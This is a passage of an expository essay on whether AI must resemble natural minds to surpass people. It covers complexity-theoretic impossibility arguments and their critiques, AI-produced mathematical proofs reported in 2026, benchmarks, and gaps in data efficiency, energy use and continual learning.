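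### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) locates the error in the first step. He points out that the samples in Perfect-vs-Chance have nothing to do with people, so a method that learns human behaviour might fail on them, and then the procedure would not work. The proof's appendix avoids this by requiring M to succeed "regardless of the distribution", but the theorem is then about a method that can learn any pattern, which is far more than Dr. Ingenia needs.

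Guerzhoy shows what goes wrong in the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that no machine can learn to classify those photographs, which a convolutional network learned to do in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones (average brightness below or above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255), which is certainly a tractable task.

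The underlying mistake is to assume that the case that matters is hard because the hardest cases of the problem are. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with satisfiability, the problem of meeting a list of conditions by making each of many statements true or false. Planning a party is a problem of this kind if each condition is a list of options, such as "invite Ann, invite Bob or leave out Carol," and you have to choose at least one. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest in NP. But it is easy if each condition names only two guests. If the condition is "invite Ann or leave out Bob," then inviting Bob forces you to invite Ann, and you can follow such consequences from guest to guest.

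AI's recent record also suggests that worst-case hardness is a poor guide to how hard a problem is in practice. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), AI and other advances have brought most of the benefits people expected from fast solutions to every NP problem, although modern codes remain unbroken.

The hard cases in Hirahara's proof are especially unlike human behaviour. Their hidden rule is a parity, which means that y depends on whether an odd number of certain bits in x are 1. Hirahara notes that a standard method for solving simultaneous equations easily finds a rule that fits the samples. Deciding whether an unusually short program could express the rule is hard. Writing the rule out in the obvious way takes about n bits, one for each position in x, so these cases are hard only if the program has to be shorter than x, the description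 of a single situation. LLMs are far longer than that, since even a 5,000-word prompt comes to only a few hundred thousand bits, far fewer than the number of parameters in a model like Chinchilla.

Cryptography provides hard cases that don't depend on such a tight limit. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) recounts Leslie Valiant's 1984 observation that if certain codes are secure, some functions that are easy to compute are impossible to learn quickly from examples. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) concludes that the Ingenia theorem proves a similar claim, that some functions are unlearnable, but doesn't prove that human-level language is one of them.

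### Could the proof be repaired?

Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem allows only distributions that a computer can sample from efficiently, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this still admits countless distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. For instance, human chess moves almost always follow the rules of chess, but the restriction doesn't require even that. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's criticism in 2026. Van Rooij's group has not given up its conclusion, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the warning against mistaking AI artefacts for minds. The warning doesn't fill the gap in the proof, though it may be good advice for psychologists.

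A better defence is that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, including the scrambling functions used in cryptography, which nobody could learn from their inputs and outputs alone. But a learner that also saw the intermediate steps might find each one easy, and one that had read a description of the function could follow it. Guerzhoy adds that the problem very likely becomes tractable if the training data include computer code for the procedures people use. The theorem's condition is also an average over all situations, so a few unlearnable ones would not stop a program from beating chance.

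LLMs also seem to meet the theorem's low standard. Asked for the capital of France, an LLM answers "Paris", as a person might. A random string of five letters would be "Paris" about once in 12 million tries. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that AI looks human-like only until researchers test it rigorously. Such tests do often expose large differences from people, but a system can fail a demanding test and still do far better than chance. No single system can refute the theorem, because it is about how difficulty grows as situations get longer. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't predict how well a system will do in situations as long as those people deal with.

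### Why every learner needs a bias

Guerzhoy's example of dark and bright images works because a learner can start with a good guess about what kind of rule to look for. Machine learning researchers call this guess an inductive bias. Without one, a learner can't infer anything from examples about cases it hasn't seen.

Suppose a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner has seen the answers for seven of them. Two rules fit those answers, one giving 0 for the last string and the other giving 1. If every rule is equally likely, no method can do better than a coin toss on the last string. No-free-lunch theorems generalise this result by showing that, averaged over all possible rules, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases.

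Some rules occur more often in the real world than others. There are 2¹⁰⁰ black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, and vastly more ways to sort them into two groups. But a learner that assumes the groups differ in overall brightness only has to find the brightness that separates them, which takes few examples. Convolution is a more useful bias for photographs, because the same filter will find an object wherever it appears.

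A bias can also be a handicap, as the parity problem shows. Suppose a lamp lights when an odd number of certain switches are on, and the learner must find out which of 100 switches count. A guess that is wrong about even one switch predicts the lamp no better than a coin toss, so the learner can't tell when it is getting closer. *The subset parity learning problem* explains that this is why methods that learn by small adjustments, such as backpropagation, cannot solve the problem in a practical number of steps. But a learner that treats each observation as an equation can usually find the answer after little more than 100 observations.

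The method used to train LLMs has proven limits, but people are also very bad at spotting parities from examples. To turn this into an argument against scaling, someone would have to show that important human abilities resemble parity, and that no practical change to the training or the data would help. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find good biases for training AGI, and that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

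### What a sound proof would show

Even a correct version of the Ingenia theorem would be about imitating people, not surpassing them. A program could fail the theorem's condition by always choosing better chess moves than any person would, because those moves might not be in Bₛ. Developers who reward a model for correct proofs do not require it to match what people do.

The proof would also apply to biological designs, because Dr. Ingenia can use any method, including evolving a network, growing it from one cell or raising it in Nikolić's kindergarten. Children learn to behave like people from a limited number of examples, presumably with the help of evolved biases. If the theorem ruled out learning human behaviour by any method, it would also rule out the way children learn it.

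Guerzhoy similarly argues that if evolving creatures with human-level language is intractable, then either every NP problem has a fast solution or something fantastically unlikely happened on Earth. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that, unlike Dr. Ingenia, evolution did not have to match an existing pattern of behaviour. That is true, but neither do developers who only want a highly capable machine.

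Copying the human mind more directly might not avoid this difficulty. Patricia Rich, de Haan, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *How hard is cognitive science?* (2021) that working out which mental processes produce a given set of behaviours is intractable in general. This result, too, is about the general problem, so it doesn't show whether the human mind is one of the hard cases. But anyone who accepts this kind of argument against scaling should also accept it against reverse-engineering the mind from people's behaviour.

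### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose made an older argument that brains are an exception. In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. For a set of rules F, Gödel constructed a statement G that amounts to "F cannot prove G". If F proved G, G would be false, so F would have proved a falsehood. So if F proves only truths, it can't prove G, which means G is true. Lucas and Penrose argue that a mathematician can see that G is true even though F can't prove it. Since the same argument applies to any F, they conclude that no program can match a human mathematician.

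The standard reply is that the mathematician knows only that G is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Nobody could expect to know this about rules complicated enough to capture everything a human mathematician can do. People also contradict themselves, so the rules that describe their thinking may not be consistent.

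People face similar limits. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", which everyone except Lucas can consistently assert. This doesn't make everyone else smarter than Lucas. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a related result about AI. If a system is accurate and people trust it to be accurate, there are problems that those people can provably solve and the system cannot. Under those conditions, no system can match people on every problem, but a system could still do much better than people on nearly all problems.

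Penrose's own explanation is that the brain uses physical processes that no ordinary computer can reproduce. If mathematical insight depended on such processes, a machine might need them too, which would support a version of the necessity claim. But the argument from Gödel's theorem gives no good reason to think that insight depends on them.

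## Where have systems unlike brains already surpassed people?

Machines first surpassed people at games. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could examine about 200 million positions a second, whereas a grandmaster considers a few at most. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned by playing itself, and beat a leading program in each game. It examined only about 60,000 chess positions a second, because its neural network steered the search towards promising moves. This selective search is closer to how people play, but it still examines thousands of times more positions than a person does.

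Jaeger could reply that board games are small worlds, where algorithms ought to do well. Research mathematics is a harder test. A computer can check a finished proof, but finding one may take an idea from a distant part of mathematics. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman thought that no algorithm could produce such insights. In 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open mathematical problems.

### Counting points one unit apart

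In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, because its diagonals are longer than one unit. A three-by-three grid gives 12. A large square grid gives about 2n, since most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

A finer grid gives more pairs. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit, a point five steps to the right is one unit away, and so is a point three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point well inside the grid now has 12 others at distance one, so a large grid gives about 6n pairs. Other spacings give even more, but the gain is slow because points near the edge have fewer others at distance one. The best construction of this kind gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks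 towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ above zero, there are arrangements of n points, with n as large as you like, that have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs. The conjecture ruled out any such δ, however small. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

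The proof starts from the familiar idea that a point in the plane can stand for a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The points of a square grid are then the numbers for which a and b are whole. Moving three steps across and four up on the finer grid means adding (3 + 4i)/5, which has length one. The model replaced these numbers with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce many more steps of length one. It then used results from algebraic number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these results well but were surprised that they had consequences for points in a plane.

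This is much like finding a new use for an engine block. The model succeeded on a problem that others had already tried. Noga Alon, a leading researcher in the field, told OpenAI it would be fair to say that everyone in combinatorial geometry had thought about it.

### An operator with no invariant subspace

The second result is about what stays in place when a rule moves everything in a space. When a globe spins, every point on the line through the poles stays on that line, so mathematicians call the line an invariant subspace. The flat plane through the equator is another, because the spin moves its points around but never out of the plane. Every rule of this general kind has an invariant subspace if the space has a finite number of dimensions (at least two) and the coordinates can be complex numbers.

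The invariant subspace problem asks whether this is still true in a Hilbert space with infinitely many dimensions. Here a point is an endless list of numbers whose squared sizes add up to a finite total. The rules, called bounded linear operators, respect addition and multiplication by a constant, and never lengthen a list by more than a fixed factor. One of them moves every number one place to the right and puts a zero at the front. It leaves no line in place, but it turns lists that begin with zero into other lists that begin with zero, so those lists form an invariant subspace. The question is whether every rule has one, not counting the whole space or the list of zeros alone. (The subspace must also be closed, which means that it contains the limits of its own sequences.)

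*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, gives the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954, Nachman Aronszajn and Kennan Smith proved that every operator in one important class has an invariant subspace. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without one in more general spaces, but the question remained open for Hilbert spaces. In 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but they withdrew it when they could not close a gap. Enflo claimed the same result in 2023.

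AI does not have to become like a natural, self-improving mind to surpass human intelligence. On 2 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that constructs an operator with no invariant subspace. The construction starts with operators on finite spaces that turn every list of numbers into zeros if applied enough times. It couples copies of such a block through small changes, repeats this in larger and larger spaces, and takes the limit. The proof that the limiting operator has no invariant subspace is by contradiction.

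An internal research model found the argument on 14 November, using a construction that OpenAI's model had produced in October for an easier version of the problem. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the proof and helped improve the writing.

Anthropic also released the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so people still have to compare the two. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) compared them and found that they match. It also ran the proof through three separate checkers, which all accepted it.

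### Famous problems and a success rate

The most famous result of the year was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean on 20 November. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said the October proof used many things people had already toyed with, but the new one looked completely different at first glance.

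In October, OpenAI also released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but said OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it builds on.

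OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative about how often a system fails than single successes are, because it came with the number of attempts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts with solutions or significant progress in 372 groups of results, or roughly one group for every 11 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took on average the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its strongest service for the public.

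The model solved about one in 11 of these problems, none of which people had managed to solve. That rate is hard to interpret because OpenAI has not disclosed which problems the model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out, and no group of mathematicians has attempted the same 4,000 under the same conditions. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof by then, so the rest may contain more mistakes.

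### Codes, software and exams

AI systems have also outdone specialists in cryptography, where success is again easy to check. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to resist forgery even by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computation to find, and it effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

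METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a broader measure. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This "time horizon" was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer and harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, which few employers would accept from an experienced programmer.

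Exam scores have risen just as quickly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that about five years ago, OpenAI's researchers were elated when a model scored 55% on a set of school arithmetic problems. Children aged nine to 12 scored 60%. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a far harder test covering many disciplines, and the best model in their paper scored 8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, though the comparison isn't exact because the newer model could use tools. The exam also consists of questions with known answers, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model could do a specialist's job.

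### What is public about the systems

These results count against the necessity claim only if the systems are algorithmically unlike brains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes it as a large language model, and OpenAI describes the model behind the unit distance proof as a general-purpose reasoning model that wasn't trained specifically for mathematics. But neither company publishes the detailed architecture of its leading models. The models are probably transformers or close relatives, since most developers who publish their designs use those, but outsiders can't rule out an unusual component, or even one borrowed from neuroscience.

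There is no sign, though, that these models developed from a single cell or through a childhood, as natural minds do. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model behind its autumn results on 28 August. By 21 September, the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems.

Another possible objection is that people did the important part of the work, but how much they did varies widely. For the unit distance problem, people chose a collection of Erdős's problems and ran the model on it. Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the resulting paper has no human authors, although two people verified the proof. Most of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt. The part of the prompt that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) contains encouragement but no mathematics.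 It told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it".

People sometimes had to push the systems harder. Anthropic says that Claude reached a result about Riemann's function in August only "after some encouraging prompts". Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found that a prompt in Anthropic's cryptography work repeated that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". OpenAI spent more on the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about how fluids flow, which it solved in September with a large swarm of agents and millions of dollars of computation. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI aimed its model at the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one.

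The Riemann proof involved much more human guidance. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and directed the search towards certain ideas. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes combining two ideas from a simplified setting and finding the right place to apply them, after which Claude "far outpaced" its human partner. The proof was therefore a joint achievement. But Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge admits to not yet understanding all the arguments, so Claude can't simply have filled in the details of a human proof.

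Such cases have made it harder to decide which results to credit to AI. The research group Epoch AI maintains a list of unsolved mathematical problems for testing AI, and used to credit AI only with solutions it reached entirely on its own. It changed this policy in September 2026, after people who were actively directing AI had solved several of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *Open Problems*.

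### Where nobody can mark the answer

Almost everything in this record has an answer that somebody can check. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. A wedding plan can't be checked like a proof, because the planner has to guess what the couple will care about on the day and gets only one chance to learn whether the guess was right.

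Part of the gap may come from measurement, since progress is harder to see where people don't agree on how to score it. METR finds that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. But progress on those tasks is likely to be slower, because reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked.

In mathematics too, an AI can surpass people at proving theorems without surpassing them at the subject as a whole. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and they want to understand the answers. After OpenAI announced its solution to Navier–Stokes, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter warning that using open problems to test models could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed it. The unit distance proof did somewhat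 better at adding understanding. The mathematician Thomas Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether it had taught people something new about the problem. OpenAI itself says that people still choose the problems that matter.

Driving is a more familiar example of the difference between average performance and coping with the unexpected. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), Fortune reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Yet in November 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic.

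Most human drivers would understand what a line of police cars across the road meant, even if they had never seen one. Waymo says that nobody was hurt, and a few incidents don't outweigh a safety record built over hundreds of millions of miles. If the aim is to prevent injuries, the cars are better drivers than people. But they can fail in situations that people find easy, and when such situations are rare, the failures barely affect the average.

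### Which versions of the claim survive?

In the narrowest sense of "surpass", beating people at a particular task, AI does not need to become like a natural, self-improving mind. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using a search procedure that engineers wrote by hand and that no brain could carry out.

The mathematical results refute the idea that original discovery is beyond algorithms. They are slightly less direct evidence than Deep Blue against the claim that AI must become like a natural mind to surpass people, because LLMs learn from human writing and might have picked up some of the brain's procedures from it. Test scores can't show whether this happened, since it depends on what goes on inside the networks.

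No system has refuted the claim in the broad sense, which requires greatly exceeding people in virtually all domains. One company's cars drive more safely than people and another's model proves theorems, but these are separate systems. Genewein and colleagues set the standard for superintelligence as reliably outperforming tens of thousands of experts who work together for ten years, and the record against that standard is uneven. A person working with an AI exceeded it on the Riemann hypothesis, which had resisted mathematicians for 167 years. But OpenAI's model produced a publishable result for only about one in 11 of the problems it attempted in October, which is far from reliable.

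Anyone who still defends the claim in this sense has to explain what the remaining domains require that mathematics does not. The best candidate is judgement in open-ended situations, which Jaeger named before most of these results existed. A defender would also have to show that only something like a natural mind can have such judgement.

If surpassing people means having everything distinctive about human thought, none of these results matters. Stewart could accept them all and still say that the machine felt no joy in proving the theorem.

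## What do brains still do better, and must AI copy them to catch up?

Brains have other advantages over AI that are easier to measure than judgement. People learn to talk from far fewer words than an LLM reads, and their brains run on about 20 watts. People also keep learning all their lives and can make tea in a kitchen they have never seen before.

An advantage like this supports the claim that AI must become like a natural mind only if a machine needs the advantage to surpass people and can get it only by copying the brain. If developers can afford enough text and computation to make up for inefficient learning, the inefficiency makes AI more expensive but doesn't prevent it from surpassing people.

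### Words heard and tokens read

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites studies in which children handle grammar much as adults do by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. *Motif 3* (2026) describes an LLM that learned from about 12.5 trillion tokens. At the usual rate for English of about three words to every four tokens, that is about 190,000 words for every word the child heard.

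The gap has grown. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025), which covers a competition held in 2023, puts it at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. But the raw ratio overstates the machine's disadvantage, because Motif 3 also learned programming, mathematics and Korean from its text, and no five-year-old has mastered those after 50 million words of English.

The BabyLM challenge makes a fairer comparison by limiting a model's training data to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The main grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys to the car are lost" and "The keys to the car is lost", and the model has to give the correct one a higher probability. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed got 81% of the pairs right after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. People get about 90% individually and 96% when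 their answers are pooled.

Models do much worse on some rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is tired" into a question, a child has to move the second "is" to the front. Moving the first one gives "Is the boy who smiling is tired?" Models trained on up to 50 million words did hardly better than chance at forming questions, even with an advantage children lack: they went through the same text several times. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit of ten passes, which still lets a model see a billion words.

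Training on childlike text has so far made little consistent difference, though it should help if copying childhood were the way to close the gap. Small models scored the same on the grammar test whether they learned from 4.3 million words of conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Many entrants have tried putting easy sentences before hard ones, but this hasn't reliably helped either. The most effective entries in 2025 changed the network or the training task. One was trained to fill in blanks, with a focus on the words that were hardest for it to predict. Even so, no entry in the 100-million-word category beat the previous year's winner on the language tasks.

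Computation can partly make up for a shortage of text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues worked with only 200 million tokens. Their method, which took nothing from studies of children, combined several networks trained on the same text and penalised large weights about 30 times more heavily than usual. They estimated that a standard method would have needed about five times as much text to do as well.

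A factor of five is tiny compared with 190,000, but developers may not need to close the whole gap. Some BabyLM models already match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar test, so much of the extra text goes towards other abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt. According to research that Charpentier and colleagues cite, the circuits for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 25 to 50 times the BabyLM limit.

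AI's need for more data than the brain has therefore mostly made it more expensive, because developers have had trillions of tokens to use. The brain's advantage matters more where data are scarce. If only 200 people have ever had a disease, for example, developers can't get case histories from more than 200 patients.

### Does evolution count as training data?

One reply is that children don't start from nothing. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, made this point in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy*, an October 2025 podcast interview. A zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth, so evolution must have built in most of what it needs. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a network a starting point, since engineers can't reproduce evolution itself.

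Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that evolution passes on a way of learning more than it passes on knowledge, because the genome is so small. The genome holds about a gigabyte. At 2.85 bits per token, Chinchilla's predicted loss, that is as much information as 2.8 billion tokens of text, less than a four-thousandth of the text Motif 3 was trained on. Evolution can't have passed on a large store of knowledge. But a page that explains how to multiply is more useful than a million pages of multiplied numbers, so a short inheritance could still spare a child an enormous amount of experience.

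Karpathy accepted much of the objection but said that pretraining both fills the network with facts and builds circuits for solving problems and learning from the prompt. He would like to keep the circuits and remove many of the facts, because he thinks they get in the way. In *Andrej Karpathy*, Willison (2025) quotes his complaint that coding models kept misunderstanding his unusual program because they remembered too many typical ones.

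Whether to count evolution depends on the question. If the question is how much experience it took to produce a capable mind from nothing, evolution should count, and brains then look much less efficient. If it is how much experience a mind needs to learn the next thing, both evolution and pretraining should be left out. The right comparison is then between a person and an already trained LLM, both learning something new. The LLM does well at learning a made-up word or a pattern in a table, but worse at learning a job.

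Evolution can explain at most part of that difference. Sutskever has pointed out that people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, though their ancestors had no use for either. This suggests that people have a good general way of learning as well as inherited knowledge about walking or seeing. Engineers can't tell from this what that way of learning is, or whether it is the only good one.

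### What 20 watts buys

An energy comparison between the brain and an LLM can count learning, thinking or both. The brain looks far more efficient at learning. Meta reported that training the largest version of its 2024 model Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours on chips rated at 700 watts, or about 21.6 gigawatt-hours for the chips alone. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in 20 years, so the training used about as much energy as 6,000 brains do in their first 20 years.

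But developers train a model once for all its users. Divided among 100 million users, the training energy comes to 216 watt-hours each, about what a brain uses in 11 hours.

A machine can use less energy than a brain to answer a question. Google said in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write an equally good reply, the brain uses about 14 times as much energy as the machine. So Korteling and colleagues' estimate that brains are millions of times more efficient can't hold for this kind of work. The comparison shifts back in the brain's favor when a model reasons at length, because a hard problem can take thousands of times as many tokens as a short reply.

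Energy would stop AI from surpassing people only if machines were vastly less efficient than brains. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts, and the brains of 50,000 experts draw one megawatt. A machine that needed 100 times as much power would draw 100 megawatts, which a single large data centre can supply. A machine that needed a million times as much would draw a terawatt, nearly a third of the world's electricity. Biology might then be necessary in practice, but none of the figures above suggests a gap that large.

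Richard Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, hopes to close the gap with an agent that runs on 20 watts, Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*. The founders also want it to have a trillion parameters. Sutton's co-founder and former student, Khurram Javed, says in the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that this is impossible with current technology, because just storing that many numbers in memory would probably take more than 20 watts.

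Sutton argues that if hardware efficiency doubles every 18 months, it should improve about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needed 2,000 watts today would need 20 by then. If efficiency doubled every two years instead, the gain would be 32-fold and the agent would still need about 63 watts. Oak Lab has not yet demonstrated the 2,000-watt version. Its founders take the 20-watt target from the brain, but they expect to reach it through better algorithms and ordinary progress in chips.

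### Learning without forgetting

Continual learning is a more serious gap. Imagine a tiny network that predicts a bill by adding up a weight for each item. It first trains on a bill of 4 for an apple and a pear, and settles on a weight of 2 for each. It then trains on a bill of 3 for an apple alone. Backpropagation raises the apple's weight to 3 but leaves the pear's at 2, because the second bill didn't include a pear. The network now predicts 5 for the first bill instead of 4. Weights of 3 and 1 would fit both bills, but the network can't learn to lower the pear's weight from the second bill alone.

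Catastrophic forgetting happens when new training wipes out much of what a large network knew. Training on old and new examples together largely avoids it. Brains may use a similar remedy, since rats replay recent experiences during sleep. Some companies update models already in use, but only in large batches. Javed gives the example of Cursor, a code editor that updates its autocomplete model on data from many users at once. Such updates are little use to someone who wants to teach one copy of a model something specific.

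A network can also lose its ability to learn anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. In one case, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no layers between its input and output.

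One cause is the common function that returns zero whenever a neuron's total is negative. If the total becomes negative for every input, the neuron always outputs zero. Small changes to its incoming weights then don't affect the error, so backpropagation stops adjusting them.

Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one step to the ordinary method:

1. Keep a running score of how much each neuron contributes, based on the size of its output and of its outgoing weights.
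2. From time to time, remove a neuron with a low score, unless it is too new to judge.
3. Put a new neuron in its place, with random incoming weights, so that it might detect something useful, and outgoing weights of zero, so that it can't disturb what the network already does.
4. Let backpropagation strengthen the new neuron if it helps.

Sutton compares this to planting seeds. Networks trained this way kept learning over thousands of tasks. The method borrows the general idea of variation and selection from evolution but still relies on backpropagation, the least biological part of deep learning.

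Replacing neurons doesn't prevent forgetting by itself, so Sutton proposes learning a separate step size for each weight. Most weights would then barely change when a new example arrives. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but Oak Lab hasn't yet combined the two methods and expects to spend the next couple of years doing so. Javed adds that an existing LLM would have to be retrained from scratch to use them.

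### Taking notes instead

Most developers work around the problem by leaving the weights alone and storing notes for the model to use. A program saves what happened, searches the notes later and puts the relevant ones in the context window, the text a model can work on at once. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose window holds a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, which is about what a young child hears in four weeks.

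Karpathy compares the context window to working memory and the knowledge in the weights to "a hazy recollection" of something read a year ago. An LLM is often only roughly right about a book from memory, but does much better with the chapter in its context window. Patel calculated that in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the weights amount to about 0.07 bits per token of training text, while the context window stores about 320 kilobytes per token, some 35 million times as much. But at that rate, a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes of memory.

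Sutton doesn't accept notes as a substitute for learning. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he argues that the world is too big for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning how one company works and what its clients like. On this view, such knowledge belongs in the weights, and an LLM whose weights never change isn't learning.

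The first half of this argument is convincing, but written notes can hold a client's preferences well. METR's tasks, some of which take a skilled person more than a day, also show how much a model can do without changing its weights. But a model may not use everything in a long context window well, and some knowledge is hard to write down. A violinist can't pass on good tone in writing, and an experienced negotiator may not be able to explain when to stop talking.

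Developers can also train a new version. Motif 3's training text runs to March 2026, and its developers described the finished model in August. A five-month delay is mostly an inconvenience for knowledge that many users need. But a user with unusual needs may wait through many versions, none of which learns what that user wants.

### Bodies and unfamiliar rooms

Animals look most impressive in their physical skills. Javed describes people who lost the internal sense of where their limbs are, which normally guides walking. At first they couldn't walk, but over two or three years they learned to do it by watching their feet.

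Robots have begun to cope with places they haven't seen before. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes. Their model had learned from about 400 hours of similar robots working in other homes, as well as from other kinds of robots and from pictures and text on the web. The robots put dishes in the sink and straightened bedding, but they sometimes failed. They were still well short of a ten-year-old, who can do the same chores, answer the door and notice a dripping tap.

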